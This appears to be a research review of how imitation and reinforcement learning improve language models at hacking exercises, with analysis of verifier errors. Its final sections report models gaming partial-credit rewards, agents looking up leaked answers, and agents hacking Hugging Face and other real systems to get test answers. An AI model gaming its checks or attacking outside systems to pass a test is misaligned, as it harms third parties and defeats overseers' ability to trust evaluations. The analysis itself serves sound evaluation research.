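By 2026, human and AI teams were becoming harder to tell apart. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* found registered agent accounts in 17 of the top 25 teams at the company's 2026 competition for businesses. Across the whole event, such accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags. The company acknowledges that this does not prove the agents caused the teams' high ranks. The count may also miss much of the AI use, since someone who asked a chatbot for help and submitted the flag from their own account would look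 like an unassisted human.

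## Does imitating successful transcripts make open models better at the exercises?

Imitation clearly helped the small open-weight models of 2025. A model with 32 billion parameters solved about 50% more puzzles after fine-tuning on successful transcripts, and most of the gain came from school- and university-level puzzles. It is less clear how much of the gain reflected new hacking skill.

The evidence comes mainly from Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo, two 2025 papers by the same team at Amazon's AWS AI Labs and Monash University. Two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, accepted them for 2026.

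### Two ways to make the transcripts

Zhuo and colleagues generated Cyber-Zero's simulated transcripts with DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model. They started from write-ups of 4,610 puzzles from 543 competitions and had the model produce three transcripts for each write-up. They kept a transcript only if it ended with the right flag, it followed the scaffold's format, and a language model judged that it agreed with the write-up. After they dropped the longest transcripts, 9,464 remained.

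The mistakes in these transcripts were important. When a model wrote each transcript in a single pass, the solutions had few errors, and training on them did harm. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 fell from 43 solved puzzles to 23, and the 14-billion version fell from 65 to 38. Both also repeated themselves far more often. A model trained only on smooth solutions apparently doesn't learn what to do when a command fails.

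CTF-Dojo's 486 transcripts record two teacher models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, working on real systems. Players' write-ups were available as hints for 150 of the 658 puzzles. Zhuo and colleagues separately tested six models and found that these hints raised the average number of puzzles solved from 168 to 217.

The researchers deleted the write-ups from the transcripts before training. This stops the trained model from expecting a hint, but it can leave transcripts in which the agent picks the right approach for no visible reason. Normann and colleagues collected Linux transcripts both with and without guidance. They note that the unguided ones are noisier but rely only on information the trained model will have.

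Keeping only the successful transcripts also skewed CTF-Dojo towards what the teacher models already did well. They solved 141 of the 228 cryptography puzzles but only 20 of the 163 binary exploitation puzzles. Of the 274 puzzles that supplied transcripts, more than half were cryptography and just 28 were binary exploitation or web puzzles, the two categories closest to attacking real software.

### The gains in puzzles

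The papers report percentages, but the number of puzzles solved is easier to interpret. Multiplying each percentage by the size of the test set gives these counts for Qwen3:

| Model size and training | School (91) | University (192) | Professional (40) | All (323) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, untrained | 38 | 3 | 2 | 43 |
| 8 billion, Cyber-Zero | 59 | 12 | 4 | 75 |
| 8 billion, CTF-Dojo | 49 | 8 | 4 | 61 |
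| 14 billion, untrained | 55 | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| 14 billion, Cyber-Zero | 67 | 19 | 8 | 94 |
| 14 billion, CTF-Dojo | 65 | 11 | 7 | 83 |
| 32 billion, untrained | 60 | 9 | 2 | 71 |
| 32 billion, Cyber-Zero | 75 | 26 | 7 | 108 |
| 32 billion, CTF-Dojo | 76 | 20 | 7 | 103 |

"Untrained" here means without hacking training. Cyber-Zero's smallest model solved slightly more puzzles than the untrained model four times its size.

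After Cyber-Zero training, the largest model solved 37 more puzzles than before (15 school, 17 university and 5 professional). After CTF-Dojo training, it solved 32 more (16 school, 11 university and 5 professional). Cyber-Zero's 17 extra university puzzles are stronger evidence of improvement than the five extra professional ones. Even if the Cyber-Zero model had failed all nine university puzzles it solved before training and solved 26 others, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time. But it still failed 166 of the 192 university puzzles.

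Training on the Cyber-Zero transcripts helped the older Qwen2.5 models as well as Qwen3. Zhuo and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models. The 7-billion-parameter model went from solving 35 puzzles to 54, the 14-billion one from 48 to 83, and the 32-billion one from 75 to 90. The 32-billion model started with the best school-level score, 62 puzzles, and gained only three more there.

Both papers give two different figures for their largest gain. The abstract of Cyber-Zero gives 13.1 percentage points, but its conclusion gives 11.4. For CTF-Dojo, the figures are 11.6 and 9.9. The larger figures are left over from earlier versions, but Milner and colleagues still quote 11.6 for CTF-Dojo, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) still quotes 13.1 for Cyber-Zero.

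The trained models' scores are the same in both calculations, but the starting score of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 is 20.3% in the older one and 22.0% in the newer one. The older figure probably comes from using the wrong denominator. It relies on a school-level score of 60.0%, which matches 60 successes out of the original 100 puzzles but no whole number of successes out of 91. Sixty out of 91 gives the newer school-level score of 65.9%. The smaller gains, measured from 22.0%, are therefore the ones to use.

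### Is a real computer better than an imaginary one?

CTF-Dojo came within five puzzles of Cyber-Zero at the largest model size, with about a twentieth as many transcripts. Zhuo and colleagues present this as evidence that running the commands is valuable. But the gains did not grow in proportion to the number of transcripts, so comparing gains per transcript is misleading, and it is fairer to compare training sets of similar size.

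In the closest available comparison, executed transcripts did better with about half as many examples, at least for the 14-billion-parameter model on the school puzzles. The model solved 55 of these puzzles before training, 53 after training on a tenth of Cyber-Zero's puzzles (roughly 950 transcripts), and 65 after training on CTF-Dojo's 486 executed transcripts.

Execution may not be the whole reason, since the two projects differed in other ways. The extra teacher model in CTF-Dojo probably mattered little, because the largest model solved 101 puzzles when trained on only DeepSeek-V3's transcripts and 103 when trained on both teachers' transcripts. The choice of puzzles and CTF-Dojo's limit of two transcripts per puzzle could matter more. Neither project isolated the effect of execution, which would require keeping the puzzles, teacher and number of transcripts the same and changing only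 whether the commands ran.

Cyber-Zero produced the better model at all three sizes. The volume of its simulated data made up for any weakness, since simulation let it use thousands of puzzles whose original systems had gone offline. Its models learned from invented replies, but what they learned carried over to the tests, which ran on real Linux systems.

The largest Cyber-Zero model learned entirely from DeepSeek-V3's transcripts, yet it solved 108 of the 323 puzzles, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 98. At university level, it solved 26 to DeepSeek-V3's 12. This is probably because the simulated computer had access to the human write-up, so its invented replies and hints passed on knowledge that DeepSeek-V3 lacked. Training only on successes probably helped too. The largest CTF-Dojo model also beat both of its teachers overall, with 103 puzzles against 98 for DeepSeek-V3 and 79 for Qwen3-Coder.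 But DeepSeek-V3 solved 11 of the professional puzzles, while the two trained models solved 7 each.

Calling CTF-Dojo's transcripts "verified" can overstate what was checked. Milner and colleagues point out that nobody examines how a transcript reached the flag before another model learns to imitate it, so the model may still learn a shortcut from an executed transcript.

### Could the answers have leaked into the training data?

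To limit contamination, Cyber-Zero excluded all the test competitions, while CTF-Dojo removed only the puzzles that matched those in the tests and kept others from the same competitions.

The overlap is easy to see in CSAW, the student competition that supplied the university set. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) lists 19 test puzzles from its 2017 qualifying round. The archive that CTF-Dojo drew on has 14 puzzles from that round, according to *CSAW 2017 Quals*, a page on pwn.college, a teaching site developed at Arizona State University. CTF-Dojo includes 13 of them. Some of these 13 could be test puzzles that the matching missed, for example because their names differed slightly.

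Even so, this could have affected only a small part of the training data, because a puzzle contributed transcripts only if a teacher model solved it. CTF-Dojo's list shows that the teachers solved none of its 17 puzzles from picoCTF, the source of the school set. They solved nine CSAW puzzles from the years the university set covers. From two competitions used in the professional set, they solved three HKCERT 2022 puzzles and no SekaiCTF puzzles. At two transcripts per puzzle, these 12 puzzles could supply at most 24 of the 486 transcripts. Cyber-Zero left out CSAW, yet it produced the larger gain on the university set. Direct leakage is therefore unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

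Excluding competitions does not remove all overlap between the training and test puzzles. Puzzle authors borrow ideas from one another, so a model may have practised the same trick under another name. Reusing a trick is partly a legitimate skill, since human players also learn from old puzzles, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning might also help a model use solutions it memorised during its original training, in which case the measured gain would overstate how much its skill improved.

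*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* warns about training and test puzzles drawn from overlapping pools, and calls for standard ways to separate them. Zhuo and colleagues propose, as future work, a stricter test that uses puzzles from current competitions.

### Learning to hack or learning to use the scaffold?

The most dramatic result in either paper is the weakest evidence of new hacking skill. After training on Cyber-Zero's transcripts, SWE-agent-LM-7B, the software-repair model that had failed every puzzle, solved 42 of the 91 school puzzles (46%) and 54 puzzles across all three sets.

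The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model is a useful comparison because it comes from the same family as the repair model. It solved 35 puzzles before any hacking training and 54 afterwards, the same final score as the repair model. The repair model probably already had much of the relevant knowledge but couldn't follow the scaffold's instructions. If so, about 35 of its 54 successes reflect recovered ability, and only about 19 reflect the kind of improvement the other model made.

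Fine-tuning also made the Qwen3 models less likely to get stuck repeating the same action, as Zhuo and colleagues found:

| Qwen3 model | Stuck before training | Stuck after Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 19.2% |
| 14 billion | 22.5% | 10.6% |
| 32 billion | 17.4% | 7.4% |

By a rough calculation, escaping from loops could account for about 11 of the largest model's 37 extra successes. The share of puzzles on which it got stuck fell by 10 percentage points, or about 32 of the 323 puzzles, and the estimate assumes that it solved those at its overall rate of 33%. For the smallest model, the same calculation gives about 20 of 32 extra successes. These estimates are probably too high, because models tend to get stuck on the harder puzzles. Getting stuck is also not purely a problem with the scaffold. An agent may repeat a command because it doesn't know enough about security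 to think of another.

The results from small training sets suggest that the larger models learned more than the scaffold's format, which a model should be able to pick up from relatively few examples. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 83 puzzles after training on all 486 of CTF-Dojo's transcripts, but only 64 after training on 100 of them, one fewer than before training. Training on a tenth of Cyber-Zero's data did not improve the school-level score, even though that tenth contained several hundred more examples of the format than CTF-Dojo's full set. The improvement seems to have depended on how many different puzzles and solutions the model saw, or on how good they were.

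The improvement persisted when the models picked each token with some randomness, which makes loops less common than always picking the most likely one. In this setting, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 2.0% of the university puzzles at the first attempt before Cyber-Zero training and 7.7% after it. The trained model also stayed ahead with up to five attempts per puzzle, but five attempts are too few to show whether it could solve puzzles that the original model could not solve at all.

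The gain therefore probably comes from both learning about attacks and learning to work as an agent, and the two may be hard to separate in practice. Normann and colleagues say they intended their fine-tuning to teach the model both about attacks and how to issue valid commands. A good control would be a model trained on the same number of transcripts in the same scaffold, but on tasks unrelated to security. If it improved nearly as much on the exercises, most of the gain would come from learning to work as an agent. Neither Cyber-Zero nor CTF-Dojo reports such a control.

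### Successors and newer models

No independent team appears to have repeated either training experiment. However, *CyberEvolver* (2026), a project on self-improving agents, adopted Cyber-Zero's version of the university set, without the eight faulty puzzles. This supports the repair of the test but doesn't check the training result.

Similar training has worked on other models and tasks. *CyberForge* (2026) reports on training three of Google's Gemma 4 models to imitate transcripts from tasks in which researchers had inserted vulnerabilities into software. On SEC-bench, a test based on flaws in C and C++ programs, the 31-billion-parameter model's score rose from 58.0% to 72.7% when it was trained on transcripts from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, and to 64.7% when it was trained on its own transcripts instead.

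That second result helps separate reliability from new knowledge. A model that imitates itself gets no knowledge from a stronger teacher, so nearly half of the 14.7-point gain was available without one. The benefit did not carry over well to PatchEval, a test of repairing flaws in software written in other programming languages. There, the model gained only 0.2 points on the strict measure from imitating its own transcripts and 2.6 from imitating the stronger teacher's. The 12-billion-parameter model gained much more from GPT-5.4-mini on that test, rising from 3.9% to 12.8%. Smaller models seem to gain more from a good teacher, although these tests cover different skills from capture-the-flag puzzles.

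Cyber-Zero claims that its best trained model matches leading commercial models, but the abstract's comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 120 puzzles, and the Cyber-Zero model solved 108. For the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Zhuo and colleagues report a score equivalent to 140 puzzles in the Cyber-Zero paper but 126 in their later CTF-Dojo paper. Both papers used the same test sets and scaffold, so the 14-puzzle difference is a reason to be cautious about close comparisons between models.

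The trained model was much cheaper to run, however. At the rates the researchers used in 2025, its successful attempts cost $0.59 in total, compared with $44.44 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. That is about half a cent per solved puzzle instead of 32 cents, which would matter to someone making a large number of attempts.

The leading models have since moved far ahead. The best Cyber-Zero model solved 8 of the 40 professional puzzles, a set on which Claude Mythos Preview no longer fails. Small open-weight models have improved as well. In *Feyospace-v1*, Li, W and colleagues (2026) report that training on 164,269 executed transcripts raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 21.28% to 28.19% on the university set. Even before that training, the Qwen model scored well above the 13.5% that Cyber-Zero's largest model reached. The scaffolds differ, so the comparison is rough, but using a newer general-purpose model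 seems to have raised the score more than hacking training did in 2025.

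## Does reinforcement learning on hacking tasks add more?

Reinforcement learning improves models beyond what imitation achieves, at least on the type of task they practise. It raised one small model's success rate from 79% to 93% at taking over Linux machines, and another's from 31% to 47% at reproducing real vulnerabilities. Gains on other types of task were mostly smaller, although few experiments measured them well.

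### Generated cipher puzzles

Muzsai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on generated cipher puzzles using RL, without imitation training first. The model could run Python code up to four times per puzzle. In each of about 250 training steps, it made eight attempts at each of four easy puzzles. The researchers trained one version with hints, one without, and one with hints for roughly the first half of training.

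All three trained versions of the model solved 88% to 90% of new puzzles from the same 50 types of cipher problem at least once in eight attempts. This is a large improvement even from the starting score of 35% given in the paper's text, but its exact size is unclear because the paper's tables imply a starting score of 10%. The lower figure matches the untrained model's score on all 50 test puzzles, while the text describes the trained scores as results on the easy puzzles alone. The tables may therefore compare results on a mixed set with results on an easy one, which would make 35% the fairer baseline.

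The trained models were still unreliable. In eight attempts at each puzzle, the version trained without hints solved 24% of the puzzles at least five times, and the other two versions solved 14% that often.

The reward also gave partial credit to attempts that failed. An attempt earned 1 point for the right flag, 0.5 for code that ran without errors, 0.2 for a valid request to run code and 0.1 for an answer in the right format, so it could earn 0.8 points without solving the task.

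During training, the share of attempts that found the flag rose from about 10% to 30%. The share with working code rose from 39% to 56%, and the share with a correctly formatted answer from 40% to nearly 80%. Multiplying each change by its reward suggests that about 60% of the increase in reward came from solving more puzzles, and the rest from running code and formatting answers properly. Some of the extra flags probably came from better habits too, because early in training the model often wrote code that would have worked but made up an answer instead of waiting for the result.

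Muzsai and colleagues ran an outside test on 120 picoCTF puzzles, which cover web, forensics and other categories as well as cryptography. The two versions that had seen hints solved 18% of the puzzles within eight attempts, and the version without hints solved 8%. The untrained model solved 7% according to the paper's table and 10% according to its text.

The model's 18%, or about 22 of the 120 puzzles, may have been close to the most it could solve. The agent could not efficiently process the files that came with 95 of the puzzles, such as images and compiled programs, which left only 25 (21%) fully within its reach. The version trained without hints is better evidence that the skill did not carry over. It did about as well as the others on cipher puzzles but solved only about ten of the picoCTF puzzles. Each version was trained only once, though, so some of that difference could be luck.

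The researchers also report transfer to a multiple-choice cryptography test, where the version trained first with hints and then without them improved from about 4% to 19% with eight tries per question. Random guessing among eight options would be right at least once in eight tries about 66% of the time. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models often failed to give a usable answer, so the improvement is weak evidence of what they know about cryptography.

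### From puzzles to practice break-ins

*Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined two kinds of RL in another 8-billion-parameter model. The model first earned rewards for matching the commands in more than 500 expert walkthroughs of break-ins on practice machines. It then attempted the school-level InterCode-CTF puzzles, earning small rewards for valid commands and a large one for finding the flag.

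The researchers tested it on Cybench's professional puzzles and on AutoPenBench, a set of 33 break-in tasks, some of them based on known real vulnerabilities. With three attempts per task, their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Training | AutoPenBench (33) | Cybench (40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Imitating the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| RL on the walkthroughs | 3 | 5 |
| RL on the puzzles | 3 | 4 |
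| Both kinds of RL | 8 | 6 |

The improvement on AutoPenBench is unlikely to be luck. If the model kept its one original success and gained seven more, the probability of a result this one-sided occurring by chance would be about 0.016. The three extra puzzles it solved on Cybench could easily be due to chance. AutoPenBench is also somewhat similar to the training data, since the walkthroughs included break-ins on practice machines.

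Imitation worked well for Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo but added nothing here, possibly because expert walkthroughs tend to leave out dead ends. Cyber-Zero's models also got worse when trained on solutions with few mistakes.

### Taking control of a Linux machine

The experiment by Normann and colleagues separates imitation from RL more cleanly, and its task is closer to a real attack. The agent starts with an ordinary user's account and must gain full control of the machine, which is known as privilege escalation. The verifier checks whether the agent can read a secret that only the administrator can open.

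A program generated the training machines from ten families of weakness, such as reused passwords and badly configured scheduled jobs. Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, was first trained to imitate 2,000 successful transcripts from the much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash. It then succeeded in 73% of runs on machines reserved for validation when DeepSeek had not been given the solution, compared with 65% when it had. Reinforcement learning followed, with eight attempts at each machine.

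The final test used 12 fixed machines, with ten runs on each and a limit of 20 rounds per run:

| Model | Successful runs out of 120 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 49 | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation | 95 | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation and RL | 112 | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, untrained | 62 | 51.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, untrained | 97 | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 119 | 99.2% |
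| Claude Opus 4.7 | 120 | 100% |

Imitation added 38 percentage points and RL another 14, although RL used about seven times as much compute. In an earlier study, a professional tester with seven years' experience solved about 75% of the same machines, under different limits on time and tools.

RL mostly helped the model finish attacks that it already partly knew. Eleven of the 17 extra successes came from two machines on which the imitation-trained model had often run out of rounds. It had tried too few passwords on one and had not completed a multi-step attack in time on the other. After RL, it succeeded in all ten runs on each machine. When each run had only five rounds, the RL-trained model beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 78% to 67%.

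Nearly all of the improvement came from rewarding success. On the validation machines, the imitation-trained model succeeded in 76% of runs. RL with a reward for success and a small penalty for malformed commands raised this to 88%. Adding a bonus for using less computing time raised it to 90%, a difference well within the noise of 100 runs.

After 1,000 steps, however, success on the validation machines had fallen under all four reward schemes, while success on the training machines stayed high. With the success label alone, it fell from 88% to 83%, which could be chance. With a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, it fell from 90% to 75%, and by then the model often tried familiar attacks before checking whether the machine was vulnerable to them. Normann and colleagues avoided most of this decline by using the model from step 300.

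They also took unusual care to prevent contamination, excluding the test machines' passwords, file names and vulnerable programs from the training data and searching every transcript for them. The main comparison used detailed instructions, which suited the untrained model best, so bad wording doesn't explain the gains. With brief instructions, the untrained model's score fell from 42% to 22%.

Even so, ten of the 12 test machines had weaknesses from families that the model had practised, and it solved all ten in every run. All eight of its failures came on the one machine from the software-container family, which the researchers had left out of the training. In every failed run, the agent noticed the weakness but could not use it to take control of the machine. One excluded family is too little to establish how well such training generalises, but these failures are a reason not to read 93%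 as a success rate for privilege escalation in general.

The specialised model is cheap to train and run. Normann and colleagues estimate that its final training runs cost $121, not counting the teacher's transcripts and earlier experiments. Each success cost about a fifth of a cent, compared with 18 cents for Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who needed only these techniques would have little reason to pay for a frontier model. But every test machine had a weakness to find, so the experiment did not measure how the agent would behave on well-secured machines.

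### Real vulnerabilities at a large developer

Xiaomi's October 2026 report, *MiMo-V2.6*, describes hacking practice as a small part of a very large training run. Security tasks made up 4% of the RL mix, which works out at about 1,000 of the 25,000 attempts in each training step. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for Pro, the larger of its two main models, with about a trillion parameters, and $0.9 million for Flash, which has 310 billion.

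In these tasks, the agent receives a software project and a description of a known flaw, and has to create an input that triggers the flaw. Xiaomi chose this type of task partly because OSS-Fuzz, a service that automatically tests open-source software, has tens of thousands of confirmed cases. Xiaomi considers CyberGym's method of checking success unreliable and replaced it with a stricter comparison of the crash's type and location.

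The new models scored far higher than their predecessor, MiMo-V2.5 Pro, on tests of real vulnerabilities:

| Test | What the agent has to do | V2.5 Pro | V2.6 Flash | V2.6 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – |
| SEC Bench Pro | Trigger a complex flaw from a bug report | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | Make progress towards full control | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
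| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working attack | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

CyberGym and the training tasks both draw their flaws from OSS-Fuzz, so the CyberGym scores show how well training works when the test is very similar to it. Any individual flaws that appear in both would raise the scores further. Xiaomi also corrected some of CyberGym's test environments, so its 94% is not directly comparable with the 83% that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview.

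Scores were much lower when the agent had to do more than cause a crash. In ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, agents start with an input that triggers the flaw, which is what MiMo's security training teaches a model to produce. Flash scored slightly higher than Pro on CyberGym but only a third as high as Pro on ExploitGym.

Pro scores much higher on *ExploitBench* (2026) than on ExploitGym, probably in part because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, while ExploitGym counts only complete exploits. The tests also use different software, so the two percentages would not be directly comparable even if both tests were scored the same way.

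Pro's rise from 0.2% to 17.8% on ExploitGym is still a real improvement in building exploits, but it is hard to know how much of it came from the security tasks. More than two-thirds of the RL tasks involved coding, and Xiaomi also trained Pro on agents' transcripts before RL and on lessons from specialised models afterwards. Practice at triggering flaws might have taught Pro to reason about a program's memory, but so might getting better at coding and debugging. Separating these explanations would take a second training run without the security tasks, which would be expensive at this scale.

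Xiaomi made a cleaner comparison with a much smaller model. Qwen3.5-9B scored 5.7% on an in-house test of reproducing vulnerabilities. Training it to imitate data generated by MiMo models raised the score to 31.3%, and RL on about 1,000 security tasks then raised it to 47.0%. Because Xiaomi ran RL separately for each subject, the last 15.7 points came from RL on security tasks alone. But the test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the result does not show whether the model also got better at building exploits.

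### Other developers and the market for environments

Less is known about such training at the leading American developers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announces that the company is supplying "frontier cyber models" to security firms. The name does not show where the models got their skill, much of which could come from general training in coding. OpenAI has tried hacking-specific training on its open-weight model gpt-oss, which provides evidence on whether already capable models benefit.

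There is clearer evidence that developers are buying RL environments for hacking. Bugcrowd (2026), a company best known for organising outside hackers to test its clients' software, launched a line of these environments in May 2026 and says that leading model developers already use them. Each environment consists of a vulnerable system and a verifier that marks each attempt. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the technology came from Mayhem Security, which Bugcrowd acquired in November 2025. Buying the environments appeals to developers because building their own could take years.

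Bugcrowd's product page, *Cybersecurity RL environments for frontier AI*, advertises more than 100,000 environments. The company says it uses real flaws from open-source software and no synthetic data, although flaws repackaged as environments are still partly synthetic in the broader sense. Xiaomi has released about 1,000 of its own vulnerability tasks for anyone to use.

Bugcrowd divides its training into five skills: finding a flaw in source code, proving that an attacker can trigger it, using it to take control, repairing it, and checking whether new code introduces one. The first three are useful for attacks, and the first two are also useful for defence. The third skill, taking control, goes beyond the reproduction tasks that Xiaomi describes.

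David Brumley, Bugcrowd's chief AI and science officer, also co-created ExploitBench. In *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, Brumley (2026) argues that hacking environments should recognise distinct discoveries and deeper exploitation skills as well as rewarding crashes. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but MiMo's results support it, because the two models were almost equal at causing the right crash but differed widely at exploiting flaws. Bugcrowd's figures show that its product is large, but not how much a model gains from training on it.

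### How far do the gains spread?

The gains carry over most readily to new examples of a practised task, even when a different model carries out the attack. In *Mastermind*, one model wrote short plans for reproducing vulnerabilities and a separate agent followed them. The planner trained on 260 CyberGym tasks, first by imitation and then by RL, using attempts by GPT-5.4 mini. On 200 held-out tasks, replacing an untrained planner with the trained one raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 45.0% to 60.0%. It also raised GPT-5.5's rate from 72.5% to 84.5% and GLM 5.1's from 58.5% to 71.0%, although the planner had not trained with either model.

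These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of the training. GPT-5.5 solved 77.0% of the tasks without a separate planner when it could learn from notes on its own failed attempts. The trained planner beat that simpler method by 7.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 7 for GPT-5.4 mini and 4 for GLM 5.1. The experiment also does not separate the effect of RL from that of the imitation training before it. The planner's skill carried over to other models, but all of the test tasks came from CyberGym, so the experiment did not test whether it carries over to other kinds of attack.

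Skills can also carry over to unfamiliar scaffolds. Xiaomi trained a model on coding tasks in four scaffolds and tested it in three others. Its average score in those three rose from about 50% to 66%, so it had learned more than how to operate the scaffolds it trained in. Hacking agents may benefit in the same way, but the experiment covered only coding.

It is much less clear whether RL on one type of hacking improves another, because the results from cipher puzzles, practice break-ins, privilege escalation and MiMo are either mixed or hard to attribute to the hacking practice. This evidence suggests that RL brings large gains on new examples of what a model has practised, and modest, unpredictable gains on other tasks.

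Narrow transfer would limit attackers less if developers trained models on most of the techniques attackers use. Normann and colleagues' ten families covered most of their test, and a supplier with thousands of environments can cover far more techniques. The remaining gaps would matter mainly for unusual systems and new kinds of attack, for which nobody has yet built an exercise.

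## What goes wrong when the success label is mistaken or gamed?

A mistaken success label distorts a test score and, in training, also reinforces the wrong behaviour. Both problems are worst on tasks the model rarely solves, which are also the tasks where capable models seem most likely to cheat.

### How a small error rate distorts a score

The verifier can mark a failed attempt as a success, which is a false positive, or a successful attempt as a failure, which is a false negative.

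Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the verifier wrongly passes 5% of the failures but never rejects a success. In 1,000 attempts, there are 50 successes and 950 failures. The verifier passes all 50 successes and about 48 of the failures, so the recorded success rate is 9.8%, nearly double the true rate. About half of the recorded successes are false.

The same verifier does much less harm when the model is better at the task:

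| True success rate | Recorded success rate | Share of recorded successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 83% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 49% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 17% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% |

A lenient verifier can inflate pass@8 far more than pass@1, because each extra attempt is another chance to record a false success. If the verifier wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, a model that can never solve a task still has a 34% chance of at least one recorded success in eight attempts.

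Comparisons of scores before and after training are more reliable, as long as the false-positive rate stays the same. If that rate is 5% and training raises the true success rate from 5% to 10%, the recorded rate rises from 9.8% to 14.5%, which is roughly the right gain in percentage points. But training can also change the false-positive rate. If the model learns a behavior that raises it from 5% to 15%, the recorded rate roughly doubles, to 19.3%, even though the true success rate is still 5%.

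False negatives have little effect on a low score when they are spread evenly across tasks. If the verifier missed 5% of successes, a true success rate of 5% would be measured as 4.75%. False negatives do more harm when they all fall on the same tasks. For example, if a puzzle's stored flag is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer to that puzzle, and even a perfect model can't score 100%.

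### How the errors affect training

In supervised fine-tuning, giving the model a bad example to imitate (a false positive) is worse than leaving out a good one (a false negative). With the 5% rates above, about half of the transcripts selected for training would be failures.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO is sensitive to both false passes and false rejections because it compares the attempts in a group. If all eight attempts at a task fail, or all eight succeed, the group does not change the model. But if the verifier wrongly passes one of eight failures, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and if it wrongly rejects one of eight successes, that attempt gets −2.65.

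Random errors partly cancel out over many attempts. If the verifier mislabels 5% of successes and 5% of failures, a real success still earns an average reward of 0.95 and a failure 0.05, so training mostly reinforces real successes. Consistent errors are more dangerous because if the verifier passes the same shortcut every time, training makes that shortcut more common.

### A crash check that can fail both ways

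The verifier in CyberGym accepts an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the patched one. *MiMo-V2.6* argues that this check produces both false positives and false negatives.

Suppose the developers of a photo viewer patch a flaw, but the patch covers only some of the damaged images that trigger it. If an agent finds an image the patch missed, the image crashes both the old and patched versions, and the verifier rejects a correct answer. Now suppose the developers also happened to remove a different bug while changing another part of the program. An image that triggers this other bug crashes only the old version, so the verifier accepts it even though the agent never found the flaw described in the task. Such accidents are plausible because, as Xiaomi points out, complex C and C++ programs can have dozens of reachable crashes.

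For its own training, Xiaomi accepts an input only if it causes a crash of the type and at the location given in a report on the known flaw. This rule always gives the same verdict on the same crash. Xiaomi decided against a language model judge because the model's verdicts on the same input varied from run to run.

The task description comes from the same report, so it specifies exactly which crash the agent has to cause. Xiaomi found that CyberGym's descriptions, which a language model wrote, were often too broad or wrong. With a vague description, an agent could find a real flaw that fits the wording and still fail.

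Xiaomi's rule could also give wrong results, because one flaw can cause crashes in different places depending on the input, and two flaws of the same type can occur in the same function. Xiaomi's critique doesn't include an error rate for either check, so it is hard to tell how inaccurate CyberGym scores are.

Xiaomi audited the verifiers for its coding tasks. One agent attempted each task four times, and another judged the solutions against the task description and flagged those where it disagreed with the success label. This can catch both failed solutions labelled as successes and correct solutions labelled as failures, but it relies on the second agent's judgement.

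### Invented flags, partial credit and leaked answers

Some models earn rewards for work they haven't done. Muzsai and colleagues used a verifier that would almost never accept an invented flag, but an answer with one could still earn points for its format. They therefore deducted points when the model made up the output of its code or gave a flag before doing any work.

Partial credit caused more trouble on hard puzzles. In early experiments, the models learned to collect points for correct formatting and syntax and stopped trying to find the flag. GRPO helps explain why. Suppose none of eight attempts finds the flag, but four earn 0.8 points for code that runs and four earn 0.3 because their code fails. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as in a pass-or-fail group where half the attempts found the flag. Training therefore pushes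 the model as hard towards code that merely runs as it would towards a solution.

Leaked answers are harder to detect because the final answer is correct. In Xiaomi's software-repair tasks, agents sometimes looked up the published repair instead of working it out from the bug report. Xiaomi cut off network access and removed leftover files that could reveal the answer. Another agent then searched for remaining leaks and found many that the researchers had not seen during training. They repeated the clean-up until that agent could find no more.

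Xiaomi also checked transcripts throughout training and reset the reward to zero when it confirmed that an agent had cheated. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, but each training step had 25,000 attempts, so there could have been several hundred confirmed cases per step. The 2% figure also excludes any cheating that the checks missed.

### When capable models go looking for the answers

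According to OpenAI (2026), its agents attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 to find answers to ExploitGym, a hacking test they were taking. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their full ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

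Very hard tasks seem to have contributed. OpenAI's technical report on the incident found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Any success recorded on an impossible task is false, as in the first row of the table above.

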